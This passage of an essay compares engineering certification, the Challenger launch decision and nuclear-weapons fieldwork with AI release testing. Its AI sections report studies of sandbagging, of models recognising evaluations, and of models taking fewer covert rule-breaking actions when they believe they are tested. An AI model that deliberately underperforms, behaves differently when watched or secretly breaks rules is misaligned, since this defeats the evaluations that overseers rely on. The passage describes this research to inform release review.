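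Critics also object to the number of birds used in the tests. An airliner at Dallas left 430 dead starlings on the runway, far more than the sixteen small birds in a test. Shortly after US Airways Flight 1549 came down in the Hudson River in January 2009, probably because of birds, Downer complained that the tests included no volleys of large birds, although geese fly in flocks. General Electric's use of four geese suggests that practice was already changing. In 2007 the FAA tightened the tests for engines with an inlet area of more than 26.9 square feet, after people noticed changes in bird patterns near airports. By then the industry had largely adopted the new standards, according to an FAA official in AINonline's *Bird-ingestion Test Requirements Amended* (2007).

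The longest argument is about speed. The cannon fires birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing. Critics want 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), Downer explains why a faster bird may not make a harder test. The FAA wants the bird to strike where the engine is most vulnerable, usually the front edge of a fan blade. Changing the bird's speed changes the mass of the slice each blade cuts from it, and may move the greatest stress to another part of the blade. The FAA argues that 200 knots puts the most stress on the critical point. The Airline Pilots Association doubts that anyone has proved this, and adds that aircraft increasingly fly faster than 250 knots at low altitude.

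Downer concludes that such disputes end in assumptions that nobody has tested or can test. That seems too strong for the dispute over bird speed, because engineers with enough money for test engines could fire birds at both speeds and compare the damage. The conclusion fits the dispute over flocks better, because the FAA cannot find out by experiment which birds the next aircraft will meet.

### Who judges the test

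The FAA doesn't have enough people with the knowledge to make all these judgements, so it delegates most of them to engineers employed by the manufacturers. These Designated Engineering Representatives usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. The FAA appoints, trains and oversees them, but the manufacturers pay them. There were about three of them for each member of the FAA's own certification staff in 1980, and eleven by 1992. A congressional audit office estimated in 1993 that they carried out 90 to 95 per cent of all regulatory activities.

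Several official reviews have accepted this system despite what looks like an obvious conflict of interest, mainly because a crash would cost the manufacturer dearly. Downer finds that argument credible but incomplete, since manufacturers are also under pressure to get expensive new aircraft approved. In his view, the FAA cannot solve the technical problem of judging the aircraft directly, so it takes on a social problem it can handle, which is judging whether the engineers who vouch for the aircraft are competent and honest.

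Air travel is nonetheless very safe, which Downer tries to explain in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). American rules require each critical system on an airliner to run for an average of more than a billion flight hours between failures. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years, so engineers test the components and combine the results. If each of two components has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. Bird strikes often violate this assumption, because an aircraft that hits a flock may take birds into both engines. Officials made the same kind of assumption when they calculated the effect of firing two missiles.

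Downer argues that the predictions come true because regulators actually rely on experience with earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and investigate every crash, so the record of an old airliner is a good guide to the next one. Concorde, a much more radical design, had one fatal crash in only about 50,000 flights. Downer reckons this made it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. A rate based on one crash is very uncertain, but it fits his argument that the industry knows how to make one kind of aircraft safe, rather than aircraft in general.

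AI companies gain experience quickly, because millions of people may use a model soon after its release. But the companies replace their models within months, and ordinary conversations with one model reveal little about what its successor would do with a new and dangerous ability.

### The judgement behind every test

Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who drew on MacKenzie's early work on missiles, set out the general argument in a 1993 article on the sociology of testing. Engineers who test a machine make a projection, an inference from its behaviour in the test to its behaviour in use. The projection is sound only if test and use are alike in the respects that matter. To know which respects matter, the engineers need to know how the machine behaves in use, which is what they are running the test to learn. They can check the resemblance with another test, but somebody may then ask whether that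 test was realistic enough. Researchers building a benchmark for AI models and NASA managers reviewing a launch also have to judge whether test and use are sufficiently alike.

Engineers can answer that this argument proves too much, since they have always managed with imperfect tests. Edward Constant, a historian of technology, observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most technology. A small doubt about how well a test represents use hardly matters if a machine needs to work 99 times in 100, but it matters a great deal if the machine must fail no more than once in a billion hours. A one in 1,000 chance that the test missed something important is then far larger than the risk it is meant to measure. Evaluations can therefore support a claim that a model is useful more easily than a claim that its risk of catastrophe is very low.

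### A weak model or a weak test

The sociologist Harry Collins described a related problem in physics. Around 1970 Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were not good enough. They needed a good detector to find out whether there were waves to detect, but they could not tell whether a detector was good without already knowing the answer. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

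Elicitation can lead testers into the same circle. Suppose a model solves 5 out of 100 hacking tasks. It may be bad at hacking, or the elicitation may have been poor. If the testers try harder and the score rises to 40, they know the first test was too weak. If it stays at 5, they still can't tell whether the model can do no better or they have failed to elicit what it can do. They would know when to stop if they already knew how capable the model was. A high score is easier to interpret, because a model that solves a task without cheating or remembering the answer has shown that it can do it.

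Weber's critics tried to break the circle by feeding pulses of known energy into the detectors. Their own detectors picked up these pulses better than his did. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might have a different form, so the argument returned to whether the test pulses resembled real waves. Most physicists rejected his claim by the mid-1970s. Collins thought that the experiments alone could not have forced them to, while the philosopher Allan Franklin argued that the calibration and other checks had given them good reasons. The two views are partly compatible, since a check can give good reason to reject a claim without ruling out every reply.

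AI researchers can calibrate their methods in a similar way, by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether testers can find it. Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where "sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Prompting often failed to bring out the hidden abilities. Further training worked consistently, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. The experiment also did not show that the same training would work on a model that had learned to underperform without anyone teaching it to.

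### When the model recognises the test

A jet engine does not run differently because it is being tested, but some machines do. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of using software that turned its diesel cars' pollution controls fully on only when it recognised an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for the code and ask who had ordered it. A language model may also learn to recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It may learn this during training without anyone intending it, and there is no separate piece of code for investigators to find.

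In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed a conversation. The models were asked directly, so the result shows that they can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

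*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in the model called o3. But after the training, the models' written reasoning more often mentioned being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were in a test and more if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the study could not establish how much.

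In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that the model had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. This is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity patterns inside the model that they associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved more in some evaluations. This method gives them evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. But it relies on their choosing the right patterns, and the altered model differs slightly from the one customers use.

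In early 2026 Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It found no major instances of serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model referred to being evaluated so often that Apollo could not tell whether its good behaviour would continue outside the test. Apollo therefore thought the results were little evidence either way without substantial further work, although a company could have counted the same transcripts as a good result. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic reported this in the system card.

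Companies also try to make their tests harder for models to recognise. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method that starts with real conversations, with identifying details removed. They delete the last answer, have a new model write another, and check it for misconduct. The new model sees what a real user wrote, so it has few clues that it is being tested. This makes the projection from test to use much more reliable for ordinary conversations. The method is less useful for rare and dangerous situations, such as a chance for the model to disable its own monitoring, because past conversations contain few examples. Testers have to invent those situations, and the model may recognise them as invented.

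## The Challenger launch: how a known fault was accepted as safe to fly

NASA's engineers could compare their tests with real use. After almost every space shuttle launch, ships recovered the two booster rockets from the sea, and engineers took them apart. From 1981, they sometimes found that hot gas had burned the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The designers had not expected this. The engineers studied the damage each time and concluded that the shuttle could fly again. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

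In June 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that NASA managers had gone ahead with the launch although engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had objected. Many people concluded that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied misconduct in organisations, thought so too, and chose the accident as an example of misconduct. But in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules and made a mistake.

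### How Vaughan reconstructed the decisions

Vaughan was not present at any of the decisions, so she used documents written before the accident to work out how people had understood their decisions at the time. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) calls this method historical ethnography. The Commission had deposited over 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives. Vaughan also read the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, many of them with people who had never testified in public. She obtained the engineers' risk assessments for every launch through the Freedom of Information Act and interviewed many of those involved.

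She studied the decisions in chronological order. For each one, she identified who had taken part and compared what they wrote at the time with what they said after the accident. She waited until 1992 to interview the five most important NASA managers, when she knew enough to ask them questions that the Commission had not. The Commission had only three months, and its members searched the documents by keyword, which took memos out of context.

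Vaughan's view changed in the thirteenth month, when she checked three of the rule violations the Commission had reported and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. The Commission's members had also been angry that a manager kept "waiving" a launch constraint on the boosters, because they thought this meant he had ignored an order not to fly. According to Vaughan, a launch constraint at NASA meant that a problem needed extra review before each flight, and a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after that review.

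This method can show how a judgement changed over nine years, which is longer than most ethnographers can stay. It also lets the researcher check people's memories against dated papers. But it cannot recover unrecorded conversations, and everyone interviewed after the accident knew the outcome and had a reputation to protect. Vaughan admits that the archive contained almost nothing from women, and that she did not look for women elsewhere on NASA's staff who might have described its culture differently. The archive existed only because of the disaster. Few organisations that accept a similar fault and have no accident leave such a record, so it is hard to tell how often the same behaviour leads to no accident.

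### The Flight Readiness Review

According to the Presidential Commission, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review before each launch, in which staff had to report problems up through four levels of management. At Level IV, contractors such as Thiokol examined their own tests and the evidence from earlier flights, and certified in writing that their part of the shuttle was ready. At Level III, NASA's project managers received the certificate and the contractor's charts, and questioned the contractor's engineers. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, then briefed more senior boards there.

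At Level II, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, received the project managers' endorsement of each part of the shuttle. At Level I, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired a final review about two weeks before launch, based on short briefings. A management team met again the day before launch to deal with anything new.

Vaughan describes how the lower reviews could involve fierce, day-long arguments over thick packages of charts. By the time this material reached the top review, staff had cut it to two pages and ten minutes. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol's analysis of some O-ring damage took up 18 pages at Marshall and included a warning that cold weather made the problem more likely. Nine days later, the Level I review received a single page on the damage, with the risk listed as acceptable and no mention of temperature.

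### Nine years of O-ring trouble

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At each joint, putty shielded two O-rings from the hot gas, with the secondary ring behind the primary one as a backup. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to close the joint more tightly. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened instead, by about a twentieth of an inch, so the secondary ring might lose contact with the metal. Engineers at Marshall wanted to change the design, but Thiokol's engineers did not expect serious trouble. In December 1982 NASA officially accepted that the shuttle could be destroyed if the primary ring alone failed, but many managers and engineers kept relying on the backup.

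The review papers that the Presidential Commission collected record how managers described the damage:

| Review | Damage on an earlier flight | Description |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | A primary ring eroded by 0.053 inch, the first damage in flight | Not mentioned |
| March 1984 | Erosion of about 0.04 inch in two joints | "acceptable" |
| September 1984 | Erosion in two joints, with soot behind a primary ring for the first time | "allowable" |
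| February 1985 | Hot gas past the primary ring in two joints, after the coldest launch so far | "acceptable risk" |
| July 1985 | A primary ring that never sealed, and erosion of its backup | "closed" |
| September 1985 | Erosion in one joint | "within experience base" |
| December 1985 | Erosion in two joints on flight 61-B | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

A calculation supported the judgment that the erosion was "acceptable". In March 1984 Thiokol put the deepest possible erosion at 0.090 inch, and a test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal at three times the motor's pressure. That left a margin of 0.005 inch, or less than 6 per cent. Later tests raised the limit to 0.125 inch. In June 1985, engineers took apart a joint from an April flight and found erosion of 0.171 inch. The primary ring had never sealed, and only the damaged backup had held the gas. A member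 of the Commission later suggested to Mulloy that when the erosion exceeded the expected maximum, NASA had decided it could tolerate that too, and Mulloy agreed.

Managers blamed the failure on a leak test that had been too weak to reveal a badly seated ring, and ordered a stronger one. They also imposed the launch constraint that Mulloy waived for the next six flights. But the test itself was causing damage. Engineers forced air between the two rings, and at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty. Hot gas could reach the rings through these holes at ignition. The share of flights with damage at the joint between the booster and its nozzle rose from 12 per cent at the lowest test pressure to 88 per cent at the highest. Thiokol and NASA knew the test made holes, but they wanted to be sure the rings would seal.

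### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the air temperature at the Florida launch site would be about 26°F the next morning. The coldest launch so far, a year earlier with the O-rings at 53°F, had left jet-black soot behind the rings. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second in flight, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In a 1985 bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

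That evening, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center joined a teleconference. Thiokol recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F. Mulloy objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and he may have asked whether he should wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers most strongly opposed to launching, replied that the 53°F flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

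The managers compared only the flights with damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission later added the flights without damage and found a clear pattern. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. These counts cover only the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. If the nozzle joints are included, the Commission's records show damage on about half the warm flights, so cold was not the only cause. Engineers had tested the segment joints for leaks at the highest pressure on 15 flights. All four cold flights in this group had damage to those joints, but only two of the eleven warm ones did, so the stronger leak test doesn't explain the pattern.

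Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching. Then Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend the launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

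At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy warned Aldrich that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered a Level III matter that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved. Moore did not hear about it either. The Commission estimated that the joint was at 31°F at launch.

### Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy

Vaughan calls what happened in the years before that night the normalization of deviance. In this process, a group notices a departure from what it expected, treats it as a possible danger, analyses it and redefines it as acceptable. The decision then becomes a precedent for accepting the next departure, which may be larger. Members of the group believe they are behaving properly, and their conduct looks deviant only to outsiders, or to themselves after a disaster.

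Vaughan concluded that the staff involved in the Challenger launch, the case that led her to the idea of "normalization of deviance", had followed their rules. Yet people often use the term to mean routinely breaking safety rules, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains it as deviation from "safety protocols".

Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can keep people from understanding how serious a problem is, even when nobody is hiding it. At NASA, staff left out doubts as they shortened briefings, and safety regulators depended on engineers to tell them which problems mattered. The evidence was also spread over several years. Several flights without damage might follow one with damage, and when damage became frequent it began to look routine.

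The chief astronaut, John Young, said that nobody he knew had heard of the recurring damage, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the launch constraint. Vaughan therefore overstates the case when she writes that everyone knew about the damage and differed only in how they understood the risk.

She adds a third factor, the culture of production. Managers and engineers had both learned to work within budgets and deadlines and took compromises between cost, schedule and safety for granted.

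### A gamble or a mistake?

Considerable evidence supports the view that NASA knowingly gambled. It was trying to launch more often on a tight budget. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings, because NASA lost money when a booster sank. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had solved it. He later explained that he did this because Marshall asked him to. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to keep flying to Russian roulette and said NASA lowered its standards a little each time it got away with a flight.

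Vaughan argues that these people did not think they were gambling. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in NASA's risk assessments for other parts of the shuttle too, under a procedure written before the first flight. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the earlier analyses that found the joints safe enough. NASA also often postponed launches, and had postponed Challenger's three times. The Commission had called as witnesses only the seven engineers who opposed the launch, out of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference.

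Feynman and Vaughan both describe standards that slipped after each success, and they disagree mainly about whether the people involved realised it.

Some of Vaughan's evidence is weaker than she suggests. She reads the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's 1985 memo as a routine NASA category for the effects of a failure, but in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Also, not everyone followed the rules. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but the Commission found that the one for this fault had not reached it.

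Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed at NASA and Thiokol, and only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. She acknowledges that her explanation was deterministic and that he felt it denied his capacity to act. The others said her explanation helped them understand what they had done. But they included managers whom the book cleared of misconduct, so their approval is weaker evidence for her interpretation.

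The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan overemphasized culture and underestimated the power of managers. Thiokol's private discussion supports him, since four managers made the final decision without asking the engineers to vote. Yet Boisjoly testified that managers had a right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice, which is the kind of deference Vaughan describes. Her explanation best fits the earlier flights, when managers and engineers agreed.

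### What Columbia added

Vaughan ended her book by warning that NASA was short of money again and that history was repeating itself. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but they had occurred since the first flight in 1981, and engineers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) compared the two accidents and adopted the phrase "normalization of deviance".

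The second accident supports Vaughan's claim that replacing the people involved would not be enough, because the pattern returned after 17 years. In her chapter in *NASA Cultures*, she points out that worried engineers had left a trail of memos about the O-rings but not about the foam. The lack of memos fits normalization better than a story in which managers overrule warnings. But the Board's agreement with her was not independent, since she worked on its staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents. Continued pressure to launch could also have led to a second accident if managers had been gambling all along.

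Normalization doesn't always end in disaster. Engineers found anomalies on many parts of the shuttle after every mission, and most never caused an accident. Vaughan thinks that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is part of all change. An observer who sees people come to accept a strange result still has to ask whether their analysis was sound.

### What to look for in an AI release review

An observer at an AI company would have one advantage over Vaughan, because they would see decisions before anyone knew which ones would turn out badly. Based on the O-ring record, it would be useful to note when staff set or reworded each threshold and when they first saw the result they were judging against it. AI companies have changed their thresholds, as Anthropic did in May 2026, but whether particular results prompt such changes is an open question. NASA could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths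 of an inch, whereas staff at an AI company can reinterpret a threshold written in words without changing any figure.

The observer could also follow one doubt from the testers' notes through the draft report to the version that executives read. NASA's briefings show that doubts can disappear along the way, even in an organisation with capable engineers and an open review. Anthropic's chief executive receives the reviewers' comments along with the draft risk report, which may help, but reviewers may not notice a doubt that the testers never passed on. Outsiders cannot tell from a system card how often doubts are lost this way.

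On paper, a company such as Anthropic has to show that its model is safe enough. Thiokol was also used to proving that it was ready, until the night before the launch. Whether the burden of proof shifts in the same way at AI companies is another open question, although some employees have publicly described release decisions. An observer could note what colleagues ask a tester who objects shortly before a release. If they ask for proof that the model is dangerous, the tester is in the same position as Boisjoly and may have no better data than he had.

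## The Livermore weapons laboratory: fieldwork behind secrecy

Vaughan could read NASA's internal papers because the government released them after a disaster. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied a laboratory that kept its papers secret and did its main work where he could not watch. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, where physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed nuclear weapons, including the warhead for the MX missile. He did fieldwork for two and a half years and published his findings as *Nuclear Rites* in 1996.

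Gusterson had been an activist for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to stop the arms race. The campaign once sent him to a high school to debate a Livermore weapons designer, and he was shocked to find that he liked the man, as he told Claudia Dreifus in a New York Times interview, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002). He was due to do his doctoral fieldwork in Africa, but his committee at Stanford let him switch to Livermore, an hour's drive away. The choice was unusual because most anthropologists who worked in their own society still studied the poor, although Laura Nader had urged her colleagues in 1969 to "study up", meaning to study powerful institutions at home.

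### Fieldwork without a clearance

Gusterson had no security clearance. He could eat lunch in the laboratory's cafeteria, but he could not sit in on design reviews, read secret reports or watch a nuclear test, and the scientists could not describe their designs to him.

Gusterson got his first interview through an undergraduate whose father designed weapons at Livermore. He drove down one evening to ask whether a study was feasible. The father, who had escaped from North Korea as a young man, asked whether Gusterson had brought a notebook, then spent three hours telling him his life story. He introduced Gusterson to colleagues, and Gusterson asked everyone he interviewed to suggest others. This is a good way into a closed community, but it favours people who like to talk and who know each other. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996) reports his finding that three-quarters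 of the weapons scientists were active Christians. That figure may be more accurate for the people he met than for the whole staff.

He called the rest of his fieldwork "deep hanging out". He shared houses with people who worked at the laboratory, and went to local churches, bars and a singles group. He always explained who he was and what he was doing, and accepted that people had a right to refuse. He also studied the laboratory's opponents in the peace movement. Police had arrested more than a thousand protesters at the laboratory's gates in 1982.

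Gusterson named this way of working "polymorphous engagement" in a 1997 article. Hannerz (2003) explains in *Being There ... and There ... and There!* that it means meeting informants in many scattered places, doing some fieldwork by telephone and email, and collecting evidence from sources as different as newspapers, official documents and popular culture. Gusterson was by then studying the whole American nuclear weapons community and looking at its Russian counterpart, so no single site would have been enough. He warned that anthropologists who study up may have "to abandon, or at least subordinate" participant observation, which means joining in a group's daily life (quoted in Rubinstein 1998, *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*). Anthropologists define their discipline by participant observation, and Souleles jokes in *How to Study People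 Who Do Not Want to Be Studied* about their horror at the suggestion.

### Why people joined

The scientists gave Gusterson several reasons for taking the job. The designer from North Korea wanted to fight communism. Others wanted the best equipment and the freedom to do research without writing grant proposals or competing for tenure. One man had protested against the Vietnam War as a student and left graduate school when jobs for physicists were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, thought most employees had simply needed work and liked the pay.

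Many of the Livermore scientists were liberals, which surprised Gusterson. The laboratory had evidently not hired only people who were already enthusiastic about nuclear weapons, so he looked for an explanation in what happened to the scientists after they arrived. He writes in *Nuclear Rites* that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", in a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories.

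Nearly all of the scientists were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. The psychiatrist Robert J. Lifton called this belief a form of denial, as Gusterson acknowledged in an interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in Guernica. The former Vietnam protester does not fit that description well, since he had thought about killing and chosen his job accordingly. But most of the scientists mentioned what their bombs could do to people only in passing, according to *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of Gusterson's book, and that fits Lifton's view better. It is hard to tell from interviews whether someone has settled a moral question or is avoiding it.

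Gusterson thought that weapons work required a certain detachment, and compared three scientists who had seen bombs explode above ground. One called the blast "a very spectacular result". Another found it stunning but felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and urinated in his trousers, and he eventually stopped working on weapons. He could discuss the technical side as well as the other two, so his expertise had not protected him from fear. These cases suggest that those who stay are partly a selected group, though three are too few to show that people who feel vulnerable generally leave.

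### What secrecy did

Security checks made the scientists feel they belonged to a select community and added to their pride in their skill and patriotism. The checks also led people to police themselves, for instance by staying away from peace activists' meetings. Scientists could not discuss their work at home. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Those who wanted to leave might be unable to show a new employer what they had done.

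These rules affected what people believed as well as what they could say. A designer with a doubt about a weapon could discuss the details only with others who had clearance, who had also accepted the work. Outside critics could not know the details, so they were easy to dismiss as uninformed. Some local churches attacked the laboratory on moral grounds in the 1980s, and its Christian employees suffered from it. But a minister could argue only about whether it was right to build the bomb, not whether a particular design was safe.

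Secrecy at Livermore was deliberate, unlike the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, where doubts disappeared as staff shortened their briefings. Livermore's secrecy could have its strongest effect on the beliefs of the people who knew most.

### Tests of bombs and of people

The laboratory mainly produced nuclear tests, because other plants manufactured the weapons once a design was final. A leading designer might spend 18 months preparing for a single explosion. He predicted how powerful it would be, and the test showed whether he had understood the physics.

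In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Gusterson writes that the laboratory tested people as much as weapons. Newcomers learned the work by helping with nuclear tests, and successful tests gave designers standing among their colleagues. Partly because of that standing, others believed them when they later said a weapon was reliable.

Gusterson thinks that tests also made the scientists feel safe. A designer who correctly predicted an explosion could conclude that he controlled the bomb. This confidence extended to the politics of nuclear weapons, so that a test became a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. If so, the scientists' inference was very weak, because a bomb that performs as predicted in the Nevada desert is good evidence about the design but almost no evidence about how two governments would behave in a crisis.

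Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who worked inside the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reached a similar view of the tests. She arrived in 1997, after testing had ended, and spent six years there as a researcher and participant-observer. McNamara (2006) explains in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* that tests never gave confidence in the ordinary statistical sense. A complicated test could cost tens of millions of dollars and involve hundreds of staff, so the laboratory could not test one design often enough to measure its reliability. Military planners trusted the experts because of their long record of making many different designs explode. A senior designer asked her, "Now who certifies the experts", and who would certify their replacements. McNamara cites Gusterson's book, so her agreement is not fully independent, but the designer's worry supports the idea that tests conferred authority.

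### How Gusterson checked what people told him

One of Gusterson's checks was to ask many people about the same event. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, held a two-day meeting in Washington about whether the country needed more nuclear tests. Congress had imposed a moratorium that still allowed up to fifteen tests. The directors of the weapons laboratories came to argue for more testing and found that O'Leary had also invited three physicists who wanted a ban. Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended, including O'Leary. Their accounts differed, but all ten agreed that the meeting had gone badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received as much money as before.

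Ten people with opposing interests are unlikely to invent the same defeat, but after years of retelling they could still share a mistaken memory of it. Where their accounts differed, Gusterson had no transcript to check.

He also compared what the laboratory said at different times. In the late 1980s it insisted that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without exploding some. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer at Livermore and its only public dissenter, argued that experienced designers could keep them reliable by rebuilding them as they aged. Within a decade the laboratory also said it could manage without tests, but it would rely on simulated explosions. The government paid for new lasers and supercomputers to run the simulations, spending $4.5 billion a year at first and later more than $8 billion. Kidder objected again, because scientists in this programme changed the old weapons as they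 refurbished them instead of replacing them with exact copies.

On Gusterson's last visit before writing the essay, designers told him they had great confidence in the weapons because experiments agreed with the computer codes and the designers agreed with one another. He contrasted this with a complaint in a 2012 Department of Energy report that shots at Livermore's giant laser were producing less energy than the codes predicted. A retired designer had also told him that an inexperienced designer with a code was like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgement.

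Gusterson could not find out whether the discrepancy mattered for the weapons, which would have required the secret test data and enough physics to interpret them. Lynch's complaint that Latour didn't understand the science applies only partly here, because a trained physicist without clearance could not have found out either. Gusterson could describe how the scientists became confident without being able to judge whether they were right.

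### Too much talk, too much sympathy, too much ritual

Most of his evidence about the work comes from what people told him. They may have tidied their stories, and he could not compare a designer's account of a review with the review itself. He used many kinds of evidence to compensate, but at Livermore almost none of them could show him what happened inside the security fence. Hannerz, who talked to about 70 foreign correspondents for his own study, points out that direct observation is not always worth much in modern workplaces, where people may spend hours alone at a screen. That is a fair point about a designer writing code, but it is less convincing for a meeting at which colleagues decide whether a design is ready.

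McNamara's experience suggests what Gusterson may have missed. Gusterson writes that Livermore built a consensus among its staff that it could do without nuclear tests. McNamara, who saw the daily newsletters and briefings at Los Alamos and also heard what people said privately, found the move away from testing there "more contested than official discourse might suggest". The two laboratories may have differed, but Gusterson himself had noticed in 1996 that the debate over a test ban split Livermore by age, with older scientists still wanting real explosions.

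Gusterson freely admitted that the scientists had influenced him. Before the fieldwork he had nightmares about nuclear war, but by the end he had absorbed their ease with the bomb and the nightmares had stopped. He told Dreifus that an anthropologist who hasn't been changed by the culture hasn't done the fieldwork properly. This is a reasonable defence of getting close to people, but it doesn't show how far the change affected his conclusions. MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who opposed the weapons, thought that Gusterson's liking for the designers had helped him understand them, but that he should also have judged them. The reviewer also rejected Gusterson's account of peace activists as people moved by personal fear, because activists he had interviewed for his own book had told him that they worried more about the world they would leave behind.

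A designer made the third objection at a talk Gusterson gave about his research. He came in a loincloth, carrying a goat's head with a rattle inside, and shook it every time Gusterson made a point. Gusterson thought the man was mocking him for treating physicists as a primitive tribe. The objection is serious, because the data from a test could explain why the laboratory spent millions on it, without any appeal to ritual. Gusterson's reply is that tests supported technical claims and also trained and ranked people. The evidence for the training and ranking is good, since designers described it themselves. His idea that tests reassured them "at a deep unconscious level" is much harder to check, and he added that scientists also just like doing experiments. The laboratory's change of position doesn't settle the matter either, because new machines and a guaranteed budget could explain it.

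Gusterson later regretted interviewing Russian designers in the 1990s without first thinking through the danger to them and to himself, according to UBC Anthropology's *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists*. Anthropologists, he wrote, tend to worry about harming the poor and forget that powerful people can be vulnerable too. Someone who talks to a researcher about a secretive employer may lose their career even if they don't risk prison.

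### What an outsider could learn about an AI company

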